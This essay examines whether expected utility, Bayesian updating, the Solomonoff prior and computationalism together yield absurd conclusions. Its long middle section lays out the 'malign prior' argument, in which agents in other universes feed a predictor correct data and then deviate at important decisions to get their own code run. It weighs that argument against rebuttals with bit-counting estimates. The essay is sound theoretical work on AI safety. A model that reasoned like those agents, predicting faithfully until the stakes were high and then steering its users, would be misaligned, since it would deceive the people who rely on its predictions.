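# Does maximising expected utility lead to absurd conclusions about the universe?

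## The assumptions behind the argument

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in philosophy and economics, of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The agent puts a number on how good each possible outcome would be, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the largest total. Since about 2010 critics, many of them on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, have argued that this rule has absurd consequences when combined with three other ideas that its defenders often hold: that people should revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, that simple hypotheses deserve more trust than complicated ones before any evidence arrives, and that a mind is a computation, which any sufficiently powerful computer could run. The critics say that anyone who accepts all four ideas must take seriously the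 possibility that a superintelligence in another universe is choosing what they see in order to manipulate them, and may also have to give up ordinary projects for payoffs that will almost certainly never come. This argument is a reductio, which rejects a set of premises because together they imply something unacceptable. Of these premises, the critics target expected utility, which they think cannot be a complete guide to action.

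### Expected utility

The formal set-up has acts, states of the world and outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with an umbrella. Someone who takes the umbrella ends up dry but encumbered whatever the weather. Someone who leaves it at home ends up wet if it rains, and dry and unencumbered if it does not. The expected utility of an act A is

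$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid A)\,U(o)$$

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P is probability and U is utility. Suppose that being dry but encumbered is worth 6 to this person, being wet 0, and being dry and free 10, and that the chance of rain is 30%. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6. Leaving it has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the umbrella stays at home. If the chance of rain goes above 40%, the answer flips.

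In *On expected utility* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If every life counts the same, the expected utilities are 1 and 10, so an agent who maximises expected utility takes the gamble, despite its 99% chance of saving no one. People often defend this choice by saying that such gambles save more lives over many repetitions. *Expected Utility Maximization*, by Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, shows why that defence is too weak, using a choice between two charities. One can cure a single patient. The other can give 1,000 people an old drug that has a 1% chance of working against a new strain of their disease, and it works for all of them or for none. If the drug doesn't work, a donor who picks the second charity a hundred times still saves nobody.

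Their positive case breaks the 1% gamble into a series of ordinary bets. Many people would give up one certain life for a coin flip that saves five, and would give up five certain lives for a coin flip that saves fifteen. Someone who would do both has in effect preferred a 25% chance of saving fifteen people to saving one for certain. Adding more flips, with larger prizes, brings the chance down to 1%. The two writers also ask what the people in danger would want. If 1,000 people are drowning and the safe option rescues one of them at random, each has a 0.1% chance of living, against 1% under the gamble, so all of them would vote for the gamble. These are good arguments for taking a 1% chance seriously. But as long as the prizes can keep growing, the same chain of coin flips also leads to accepting a one-in-a-trillion chance.

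Carlsmith puts more weight on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. There are four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
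- Independence: an agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers "A with probability *p*, otherwise C" to "B with probability *p*, otherwise C", whatever C is.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then A with a small enough risk of C is still better than B, and C with a small enough chance of A is still worse than B.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to swap B for A, ending up back at the start with less money. Continuity sounds odd when the worst outcome is death, because it implies that people would accept some risk of dying to eat at a better restaurant. Carlsmith thinks they would, since the probability can be as small as one likes and walking a few blocks already carries some risk.

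According to the theorem, an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. When there are finitely many outcomes, the central step of the proof is to assign utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble with chance *p* of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. In Carlsmith's example, a world of puppies is best, a world of mud is worst, frogs have utility 0.8 and flowers have utility 0.1. A lottery with a 30% chance of frogs and a 70% chance of flowers is then equivalent to a 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% chance of puppies and otherwise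 mud, which is also the lottery's expected utility.

The utilities in this proof run from 0 to 1. Several versions of the reductio need unbounded utility, meaning that there is no best or worst possible value and the stakes can always be larger, and the proof doesn't support that. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian acknowledge that expected utility supplies neither the utilities nor the probabilities, and that people have to settle both for themselves. So an agent could maximise expected utility and never worry about superintelligences in other universes, if its probabilities gave them too little weight to affect its choices. The critics' argument therefore needs a source of probabilities that gives them enough weight.

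### Bayesian updating and the universal prior

Bayes' theorem is a rule for changing a probability when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

P(H) is the prior, the probability that the agent gives to H before it has any evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the agent starts with a 1% probability that it is two-headed. Ten heads in a row are certain if the coin is two-headed and have a 1 in 1,024 chance if it is fair. After ten heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1% to about 91%.

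The evidence could shift the odds only because the two hypotheses made different predictions. If both had predicted ten heads with the same confidence, the odds would have stayed at 99 to 1, even after a million more tosses on which they agreed. An observer inside a universe would see the same things as an observer inside a perfect simulation of it, so nothing the observer learns can move the odds between the two away from the prior odds.

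Ray Solomonoff proposed a general-purpose prior in the 1960s, and most versions of the reductio assume it or something close to it. Take a universal machine, which is a computer that can imitate any other computer if it has the right program, and treat every program for it as a hypothesis about where one's data come from. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, which is the chance that a run of fair coin flips would spell it out. The universal prior for a string of data *x* is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*:

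$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the machine and ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the programs' total weight from going above 1. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024.

In a toy example of prediction, the data so far are 0101 and only three programs fit them. On a real machine, the programs would be longer and infinitely many would fit.

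| Program | Length | Weight | Share after seeing 0101 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 for ever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 8/11 (73%) | 0 |
| Print 0101, then only 1s | 5 bits | 1/32 | 2/11 (18%) | 1 |
| Print 0101, then only 0s | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/11 (9%) | 0 |

The weights add up to 11/64, and dividing each program's weight by that total gives its probability. The probability that the next digit is 0 is therefore 9/11, or 82%. If a 1 appears instead, the first and third programs are ruled out and the second's probability rises from 18% to 100%. This is ordinary Bayesian updating in which each hypothesis predicts its data with certainty.

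Part of the reason for giving shorter programs more weight is arithmetic. There are infinitely many programs, and at most a thousand of them can have a probability of one in a thousand or higher, so probabilities must eventually approach zero as programs get longer. This does not require the probability to halve with each extra bit, and it allows longer programs to be more probable than shorter ones over any finite range. It also doesn't settle which machine to use for measuring length. Programs that are short on one machine may be long on another, though the difference is never more than the length of a program that translates between them. Defenders reply that enough data will outweigh this fixed difference. That is right for hypotheses that predict different data, but no data can distinguish a universe from its perfect simulation, so the choice of machine affects their relative probability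 however much data we collect.

The universal prior is also uncomputable. Some programs run for a long time without printing anything, and no general method can determine which of them will eventually produce the data. Proponents of the prior treat it as an ideal that real reasoning approximates.

The universal prior measures complexity by description length, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen machine. This is called Kolmogorov complexity, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, included the condition "given unlimited tape as working memory" when he defined it in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). The measure leaves out the time and memory the program needs when it runs. A computer can print a million random digits in an instant, even though their description is very long. The laws of a universe might fit on a page and still take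 billions of years to play out. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), which sets out the argument about manipulation from other universes, gives the example of a program that simulates our whole universe. It is probably shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, because the universe started out in a simpler condition than the Earth did, but it would take far more computing time.

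So a hypothesis on which there are countless civilisations, some with computers larger than galaxies, need not start with a low probability. Only the complexity of its laws and starting point lowers that probability. Enormous stakes can also be simple to describe, since a short phrase is enough to specify ten to the power of a googol. Anyone who thinks that a vast universe is improbable because it would take so much computing is using a different prior.

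### Minds as computations

Computationalism is the view that having a mind consists in running the right computation, whatever it runs on. If it is true, a computer that ran the right program would have a person's experiences, not just imitate their behaviour. A simulator, meaning an agent that runs a computation containing minds or observations like ours, could then have produced everything a given person has ever seen. Someone who thinks that minds need living brains can easily reject this possibility in her own case, because on her view nothing a simulator runs could be her.

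Rejecting computationalism avoids the conclusion only for a person who asks about her own situation. The universal prior assigns probabilities to strings of data, and a machine that uses it to predict the next digit has to consider every program that has printed the right digits so far, whether or not the program is conscious. A critic of computationalism could therefore reject the idea that she lives in a simulation and still accept that a predictor built on the universal prior gives a lot of weight to simulators.

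### The reductio

The argument is against the strong view that expected utility should settle every choice, with probabilities that come from updating the universal prior. Almost nobody defends this view as practical advice. According to Carlsmith, nobody sensible recommends explicit calculation for every decision, and philosophers who favour expected utility generally hold that an ideally rational agent would choose *as if* it were maximising expected utility. On this view, expected utility is an ideal standard. An even more modest view is that it is a useful tool for some decisions but not others.

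Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, attacked the strong view on practical grounds in *How does real world expected utility maximization work?* (about 2012), using a trip Yudkowsky had made to New York as his example. Kruel argued that to show the trip maximised expected utility, Yudkowsky would first have had to work out whether the calculation was worth doing, then whether working that out was worth doing, and so on without end. He would then have had to consider every possible action and all its consequences, and either assign a probability to everything from a plane crash to alien abduction or find a principled threshold below which to ignore possibilities. One commenter replied that expected utility is "a tool in your mental toolbox", good for insurance, investments and lottery tickets. Another described using it to decide whether to drop a class, estimating the probabilities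 from past grades.

A second post, *Real-life expected utility maximization [response to XiXiDu]*, advises against using the theory in daily life. It still defends the theory as an ideal, arguing that psychologists can call a habit of thought a bias only if they have a standard to compare it with. A commenter then raised a sharper difficulty than the regress. Some people use expected utility to conclude that preventing human extinction should be their life's work, but drop it when they book a flight, and the commenter asked where to draw the line. The reply was that exact figures are unnecessary when the difference is as large as that between a mountain and a pebble.

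For flights and careers the reply is reasonable. It is less comfortable for the cases in the reductio, where the stakes are so large that anyone can see which way the sum comes out without doing it. These cases *are* the mountains. And complaints about practicality leave the ideal standard untouched, since an ideal agent would by definition have the time and memory. The reductio is an argument about what such an agent would do:

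1. In every decision, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility.
2. The probabilities in that calculation should come from Bayesian updating on the agent's evidence.
3. The updating should start from the universal prior, or from one that resembles it in favouring short descriptions regardless of computing time.
4. Computationalism is true, so simulators could produce minds like ours.
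5. If 1 to 4 are true, then an agent with the evidence that humans have must give strange hypotheses about simulators a high probability, or must let very improbable hypotheses decide what it does, or cannot work out an expected utility at all.
6. None of these results is acceptable.
7. Therefore premises 1 to 4 are not all true.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only that at least one of four premises is false. Critics need a further argument to show that it is the first. The argument depends most heavily on premise 5, and each of that premise's three branches needs its own proof. Premise 6 rests on a judgement that a determined defender can reject. The premises also vary from critic to critic. Versions about enormous payoffs usually add the assumption that utility is unbounded, and some of them don't need computationalism.

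In a LessWrong thread from the same period, Kruel discussed Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a small favour. He asked whether the puzzle shows that *combining* Bayes' theorem, the expected utility formula and Solomonoff's method of prediction leads to absurdity. He didn't list computationalism, but his example relies on it, because the stranger offers to simulate an unimaginable number of happy copies of the person he accosts. Kruel worried that tiny probabilities of vast utility would determine every decision, with no minimum of evidence required.

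The branches of premise 5 need separate treatment, because a repair for one may do nothing for another. In one branch, a strange hypothesis becomes probable. An early example is the 2010 LessWrong post *Dreams of AIXI*. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which uses the universal prior and maximises expected reward. The post argues that if intelligence and computing power keep growing exponentially, AIXI implies that we almost certainly live in a simulation now. David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes a superintelligent adviser that has the same thought while considering a question about whether to go to war with aliens. The conclusion depends only on what the agent believes, so capping its utility would not remove it. This branch is also the hardest of the three to call absurd, since a strange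 hypothesis can be probable and true.

In other cases, a hypothesis determines what someone should do even though it remains improbable. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* (2011) discusses the speculation that people might one day create infinitely many universes in a laboratory. It cites Dawrst, who expects the suffering in them to outweigh the happiness and concludes that creating them would be infinitely bad. Others might expect the reverse. On either view, the post suggests, anyone who gives to charity to maximise utility may have to spend all their donations on creating such universes or preventing them. The stakes are large enough for this to follow even if lab universes are unlikely. A cap on utility would help here, as would a prior that fell fast enough as the stakes rose.

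The same example leads to the remaining problem, in which expected utility is undefined or cannot rank the options. A 1% chance of an infinite good and a 90% chance of it both have infinite expected utility, so the formula gives no reason to prefer the 90% chance. The problem can also arise when every outcome has finite utility. Suppose that an action could lead to outcomes with utilities of 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on without end, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. Multiplying each utility by its probability gives 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. The running total therefore alternates between 1 and 0 for ever, and the action has no expected utility to compare with that of any other action.

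## Manipulating superintelligences in the universal prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the universal prior is malign, meaning that it gives much of its weight to hypotheses in which agents choose our observations to influence us. If he is right, the first branch of premise 5 holds, and a strange hypothesis becomes probable. Because the argument is about prediction, this would be a problem for anyone who relies on the prior, whether or not they maximise expected utility or accept computationalism.

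### How agents get into the prior

Suppose engineers build a camera for an AI system, record what it sees as a string of bits, and use the universal prior to predict the next bits. They make economically important decisions based on these predictions. Every program that has printed the right bits so far gets some weight, and we would hope that the most weight goes to the honest program, which simulates our universe and reads off the camera's data. The laws of physics in this program may be short, but it also needs a pointer that says where in the universe to find the data. The pointer is long because it has to pick out one planet, one camera on that planet and one way of turning the state of a sensor into ones and zeros, none of which is special in fundamental physics.

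Christiano thinks that a different kind of program could be shorter:

1. Very short programs can generate whole universes. Christiano guesses that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, might need only two to four internal states to run a universe rich enough for life.
2. In some of these universes intelligent agents evolve and, given enough time, spread until they control most of what happens. The program needn't describe them, because they arise from its laws.
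3. The agents learn that their own physics is simple. They infer that programs containing their universe carry a lot of weight for anyone, anywhere, who uses the universal prior.
4. They work out where in other universes people use the prior for important decisions, and what data those people have seen.
5. They look for the places in their own universe from which a short program could most easily read a string of bits, and they write those data there.
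6. They go on writing correct predictions for as long as that suits them. When an important decision comes up, they write something else.

A program that runs the agents' universe and reads from one of those places has matched every bit from the camera so far, so it keeps its weight, and the agents choose its next prediction. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's restatement of the argument, gives an example in which people use the prior to decide what computer program to write and run next. Agents elsewhere could answer with a program that serves their own aims, or one that recreates them in our universe.

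The shortest program that predicts the data from a camera on Earth might work by simulating another universe whose inhabitants have plans, even though this sounds wasteful. Xu explains why with an analogy to an invented programming language, in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks and repeat letters only in the command that runs the quoted text. Any security feature of the invented language is then lost, because Python runs the quoted program.

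A program that predicts correctly and then deviates need not be much longer than one that just predicts correctly, because the deviation doesn't have to be written into the code. The code contains only some laws, a starting point and a rule for reading out bits, and the agents decide to deviate for their own reasons. Their decision adds length only to the extent that it is unusual. If one civilisation in a thousand would do this, singling out a universe where it happens takes about 10 extra bits.

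### Counting the bits

The answer now depends on which program is shorter. The numbers in this table are invented, and the two universes have equally complex laws so that differences in the other parts are easier to see.

| Part of the program | Honest program | Agents' program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Pointer to the camera's data | 300 bits | none |
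| Output channel that the agents control | none | 60 bits |
| Agents who choose to do this (1 in 1,000) | none | 10 bits |
| Our camera, among all the data they might copy | none | 200 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 670 bits |

A program that is *k* bits shorter than another has 2 to the power of *k* times its weight. Here *k* is 30, so the odds are about 1.07 billion to one in favour of the agents, and they stay there as long as the two programs print the same bits. If the last entry were 240 bits instead of 200, the agents' program would grow to 710 bits and the odds would be 1,024 to 1 in favour of the honest program. The conclusion can therefore be reversed by a 6% change in the length of one program, and nobody can measure that length.

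The disputed entry is the 200 bits for our camera. Christiano argues that the agents can single out our data with fewer bits than the honest program can, because they copy only data that somebody is using to make a decision worth influencing. The honest program's pointer has to distinguish the camera from everywhere else in the universe that one could read a string from, including the inside of a star or a patch of dust. If one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, this saves the agents about 50 bits.

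The agents can save more bits by choosing whom to manipulate. There are many versions of the universal prior, one for each machine, and the agents will concentrate on people whose machine gives the agents' own universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, so targeting those universes saves 20 to 30 bits. He also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important, so targeting those decisions saves another 10. Participants in this debate call these savings the anthropic update.

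Christiano also argues that no method of prediction can do better, on average, across the data strings people feed into this prior when making important decisions than one that assigns each string its true frequency among them. Agents who write out strings with those frequencies will therefore tend to gain weight as evidence comes in. Excluding programs that do nothing interesting, Christiano puts these agents' starting weight at more than one in a million or one in a billion, a penalty of only 20 to 30 bits.

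Xu estimates the length of a program for the agents' universe using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Hobbyists who compete to write short code have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the shortest version, which a friend thinks holds about 4 bytes of real information, and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 for a rule that samples a cell. The total is roughly 16 bytes, or 10 to 1,000 to be safe. The information that we are using the prior, on a particular machine, for an important decision comes to perhaps a megabyte. The agents' program could therefore be shorter than the honest one, but this doesn't show that it *is* shorter, because it also has to produce our data. The estimate also assumes that intelligent life can grow from a pattern of 64 cells, which nobody has seen happen.

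### Why a good record is no protection

Solomonoff proved that his method makes only a limited amount of error in total. That looks like a reason to trust it, and the proof is short. Suppose that an honest program of length ℓ prints the true data, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. Its weight, 2 to the power of −ℓ, is part of the prior probability of the data however long they get, so that probability can never fall below 2 to the power of −ℓ. The probability of a whole string is at most the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each digit in turn. Taking logarithms gives

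$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{M(x_t\mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})}\;\le\;\ell$$

for every *n*. Each term is the predictor's loss on one digit. The loss is zero if the predictor was certain of the right digit, 1 bit if it gave that digit a probability of one half, and 10 bits if it gave it one chance in 1,024. With a 700-bit honest program, the losses can't add up to more than 700 bits, even over an infinite run of data. The predictor will therefore favour the wrong digit fewer than 700 times. According to *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, no other prior that a program can approximate from below has a better bound.

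But the bound limits only the total loss, not when it occurs. The predictor from the table favours the agents by a billion to one. It could lose almost nothing for years while the agents' program and the honest program agree. If the agents then deviate, the predictor gives the true digit a probability of about one in a billion and loses 30 bits, well within the 700 that the bound allows. The mistake permanently eliminates the agents' program, but that doesn't help if the prediction has already persuaded somebody to run the agents' code. Many separate programs of this kind could also take turns deviating. If half of their remaining weight deviated each time, the predictor would give the true digit only an even chance on about thirty occasions, again losing 30 bits in total.

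Two commenters argued over this under Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). One used the error bound to defend a version of Solomonoff's method with a time limit. The other replied that a program with goals can predict very well on average and still make errors when they matter most, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bound rules this out. I think the second commenter is plainly right about the mathematics, because a low average error over all predictions doesn't show that the few most important ones are accurate.

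### Whether the agents can reach the output

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, disputed the step in which the agents write on an output channel. In the usual formal model, the universe unfolds on the machine's work tapes, and the machine writes its output on a separate tape. It never reads that tape, so nothing written there affects the universe, and the inhabitants can't see what is printed or learn how their actions change it. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally short machine prints a 0. The output also need not come from a spot that looks special to the inhabitants. Cohen thinks such a spot is even an unlikely source, because if the bits came from somewhere so simple, a much simpler machine could have printed them.

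Cohen also doubts that the agents would want to deviate. If they think somebody is running their universe only because its output has been right so far, they would worry that a wrong output might end the run. Most of them would presumably vote against deviating.

Christiano accepts that the agents get no feedback and that any given guess about the output rule is probably wrong. But a wrong guess produces gibberish from the beginning, so the program that printed it is ruled out after a few digits, rather than turning the intended 1 into a 0 at the crucial moment. The agents' influence therefore depends on how much weight the prior gives to output rules whose output they manage to control, compared with rules that happen to read a camera on Earth. The agents can try many channels at once, such as sending coded pulses of extremely energetic light, arranging matter in star-sized clumps or building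 a quadrillion cameras. In a Game of Life universe they could make a single cell follow a chosen sequence, which is far easier to read than the magnetism of a moving hard drive. This seems a good answer to the point about symmetry, since the people who built the camera made no effort to make it easy for a short program to read.

The two then tried to put numbers on the disagreement. Cohen's rival to the agents was a program that searches directly for data that matter to important decision-makers and prints them, with no agents in between to deceive anyone. His first estimates were these:

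| What the program must include | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 bits |
| The output has not begun before they arrive | 18 bits |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 bits |
| They decide to copy important data | 15 bits |
| They decide to deviate | 5 bits |
| Total for the agents | 96 bits |
| Direct search, without agents | 30 bits |

A gap of 66 bits favours the harmless program by a factor of more than 10^19. Christiano replied that the 20 bits for the agents' two decisions imply that only one civilisation in a million would try this, which he found surprisingly low. He also thought the comparison unfair, because if one program may search through universes for important data, another may search for signals that agents have deliberately made easy to find. Cohen agreed that this would shorten the agents' program considerably, and tentatively put the difference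 between the two kinds of search at 8 to 15 bits, a factor of between 256 and about 33,000. This figure covers less than the original comparison did, but the change still shows how much such estimates depend on what each program is allowed to do.

Even agents who could reach the output might not try, because simulating other universes takes computing power that they could use for things they value, and because civilisations with opposite aims might cancel each other out. Xu answers that a hundred equally influential civilisations could each act with a 1% probability, so that each sometimes gets its way. If a civilisation acts only 1% of the time, its weight falls by less than 7 bits, and the civilisation may not lose much influence. In an example of Christiano's, agents with 1,000 times the honest program's weight have 99.9% of the total, and halving their weight leaves them with 99.8%.

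### Whether the agents can work out what to write

In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the agents can affect the universal prior but can't calculate the effect. The prior is uncomputable, and the agents live inside a program, so they can't compute it or simulate anyone who does. They can study only universes whose inhabitants use a computable substitute. People who want answers in a reasonable time will choose a substitute that penalises slow programs, and the agents' program is among the slowest, because it simulates a whole universe, including irrelevant galaxies, for as long as life takes to evolve. The agents therefore have almost no effect on the practical priors they can analyse.

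Self-reference makes this worse. Suppose the agents simulate a person whose predictor runs many programs, including the one the agents live in. Their simulation must contain a slower simulation of themselves, which contains a still slower one, and so on. By the time the agents' simulation reaches the moment when the predictor reads their output, they may already be past that moment.

One commenter replied that people often understand a process well enough to influence it without being able to run it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals will win the officials' trust without building a copy of the government to find out. The agents could likewise reason in general terms about which universes are common and what their inhabitants are likely to do, as humans already do when they reason about the universal prior.

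nostalgebraist answered that some approximations go wrong in kind. In the study of fluids, a model that leaves out the thin layer of air next to a wing gets the forces on the wing badly wrong, however thin the layer is. A model that gives the agents exact knowledge of the prior might leave out something equally important. The commenter's counterexample was a chess program that plays well even though it treats moves far ahead as random. Neither comparison settles which kind of case this is, and nobody has produced a formal model that would.

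The objection is also a problem for the honest program. If engineers in our universe used the exact universal prior, our universe would contain something uncomputable, and no program could reproduce all its consequences. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy makes the point in a review of Xu's post that Solomonoff's method can't exist in any universe it can learn. Anyone arguing about users of the prior therefore needs to explain how they got the exact prior or, if they only approximate it, specify which approximation they chose.

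### Changing the machine or penalising slow programs

Christiano's conclusion depends on which machine we use to measure program length. A defender of the prior could choose one on which our physics and a pointer to our camera have very short descriptions, so that the honest program gets much more weight than the agents' program. An opponent could choose one that favours the agents' universe in the same way. The error bound holds on every machine, with a different ℓ for each, so it gives no reason to choose one over another. The claim that "the" universal prior is malign is therefore a claim about the machines that people would actually pick.

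The choice matters even more for an agent that acts on its predictions. Changing the machine changes the bounds for prediction only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found no comparable guarantee for Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI. They showed that an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically. A predictor that wrongly expects disaster will correct itself when the disaster doesn't happen, but an agent that expects disaster if it tries something new may never try it, and so may never get the evidence that would correct it.

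Xu considers picking the machine at random, or from very precise historical data, so that civilisations elsewhere can't tell which machine we used. They would then lose the 20 to 30 bits they gained by choosing whom to manipulate. This works only if simulating the history takes a lot of computation and the civilisations can't coordinate to share their influence.

Another repair is to penalise running time. *Learning Universal Predictors* lists the speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, among the approximations to Solomonoff's method. Roughly speaking, it adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

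$$\text{effective length}=\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p)$$

where *t*(*p*) is the number of steps that program *p* takes. If the agents' program in the invented table took a million times as many steps as the honest program, it would lose about 20 bits of its 30-bit lead. It would still be about 1,000 times as probable. A logarithm is a mild penalty, and the honest program is also very slow, because it simulates our universe from the beginning.

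A strict time limit would exclude both programs. A commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that it would usually also exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because our universe takes so much computation to run. The best surviving program might then be an efficient general-purpose predictor that nobody designed, and it could have goals of its own. Xu reports a similar warning from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, who argues that a fast program can find and run another program that was not selected for speed. A penalty on running time therefore makes distant civilisations less of a worry, but it doesn't show that the predictor is safe.

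### Wyeth's change of mind

Kosoy thinks the problem has little to do with running time. In her review, she imagines a highly intelligent being who wakes without memories in a chalk circle, summoned by seven wizards to save their world. The being soon understands the world's physics, but she can't explain why she is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. She works out that many simple universes contain civilisations with a reason to simulate a world from exactly her point of view. Such a simulation would explain her position in the wizards' world, though nothing about its physics, so she decides to serve the simulators.

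Three features lead her there: a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to estimate what other universes contain, and hypotheses that are directly about her own observations. Kosoy calls an agent with hypotheses of this last kind Cartesian, after Descartes, who separated the mind from the physical world. Such an agent needs a rule that connects its physical theory to what it sees, and the simulators gain their advantage in the bits needed to specify that rule.

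Wyeth, who studies AIXI, used to reject the malign-prior argument. He thought that if the universal prior gave a high probability to our being in a simulation, we should take the idea seriously too, and that it made no sense to call this an attack. Conversations with Kosoy, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and others changed his mind. The universal prior doesn't assume that the predictor is a physical part of the world. It gives no extra weight to data that a predictor could observe over data from, say, the inside of a star, so a predictor that used it would assign a low probability to running inside a robot. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so that probability is too low. The agents' hypothesis benefits from this mistake because agents who want influence would simulate only observers who make decisions.

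Wyeth calls the universe that uses the prior Predictoria and the one that tries to influence it Adversaria. He quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, in which both universes have the same laws *P* but different starting conditions, *IC*. Let *K*(*x* | *y*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *x* from *y*. The two totals are

$$\text{real Predictoria: }K(P)+K(IC_P\mid P)+K(Ptr_P\mid\ldots)$$

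$$\text{simulated Predictoria: }K(P)+K(IC_A\mid P)+K(Ptr_{Sim}\mid\ldots)$$

where *Ptr* is a pointer and the dots stand for the earlier parts of the program. The laws cancel. Adversaria's technology and motives don't appear at all, because they develop from its starting conditions. If those conditions are about as complex as Predictoria's, only the pointers are left to compare. Dai supposes that Adversaria runs a trillion physical copies of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. Each copy should have about the same weight as the original, so together they would overwhelm it.

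Whether the trillion copies help depends on how the pointer works. If it gives coordinates, and all locations take about the same number of bits to specify, then a trillion locations with our data have a trillion times the weight of one. If it instead picks out the simulations and then selects number *n*, specifying one of a trillion takes about 40 bits. Those bits reduce each copy's weight by a factor of about a trillion, which cancels the advantage of having more copies. Wyeth told a commenter that a trillion simulations certainly don't get a trillion times the weight of a single one. Dai's conclusion holds only if pointers are of the first kind, or if more copies take up a larger share of the possible pointer locations for some other reason.

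A hypothesis that Adversaria interferes must also specify when. Few moments have short descriptions, since at most about two million can be described in 20 bits or fewer. As Predictoria's history goes on without interference, the moments with the simplest descriptions pass, and its inhabitants should slowly become confident that they are not in this kind of simulation. Wyeth admits that this could take many years, with the worry returning around important decisions. Dai replies that Adversaria could end each simulation after interfering and use the computer to start another from an untouched copy, so the simulations' weight need not fall.

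Wyeth no longer finds an obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he lists a good deal that Adversaria would need:

- Its laws and starting conditions must be simple.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If the program had to describe intelligence explicitly, it could use the description to point straight at the predictor in Predictoria, and Adversaria would be unnecessary.
- Life probably has to evolve fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. Wyeth credits this point to Demski.
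- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing universes that they can't physically affect, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They need enough computing power for the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with other universes that have the same plan, although none of them can compute the universal prior.

Predictoria must also be computable and preferably simple, and its inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria at least approximately.

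Demski's point is weaker than it looks, since some enormous numbers have very short descriptions and the honest program must also specify when the camera starts recording. The other conditions could still add many bits to the agents' program. The invented table added 10 bits for the agents' motives but none for the conditions that they evolve, do so in time, have the computing power and coordinate. If only one universe in a thousand met each of those four conditions, and the conditions were independent, the agents' program would grow by 40 bits and end up 10 bits longer than the honest one.

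Wyeth compares the argument to that of a Cartesian dualist who reasons that existing as a thinking being is unlikely, that a thinking creator would explain it, and that he had therefore better find out what the creator wants. Wyeth now believes that the universal prior would give this reasoning more weight than we should. But he doesn't think Adversaria starts with a large advantage over the alternatives, and he expects it to lose probability over time. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, and he is unsure whether the question is more than academic.

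## Whether a computed mind should think it is simulated

Christiano's agents only have to output the right bits, so his argument works even if nobody inside their simulations feels anything. But a person who wonders about her own situation also needs to know whether she could be one of the simulated people. If computationalism is true, she could be, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom based an argument on this possibility in 2003. His argument requires neither expected utility nor the universal prior, so it shows what follows from computationalism and ordinary reasoning about probabilities alone.

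### Bostrom's argument

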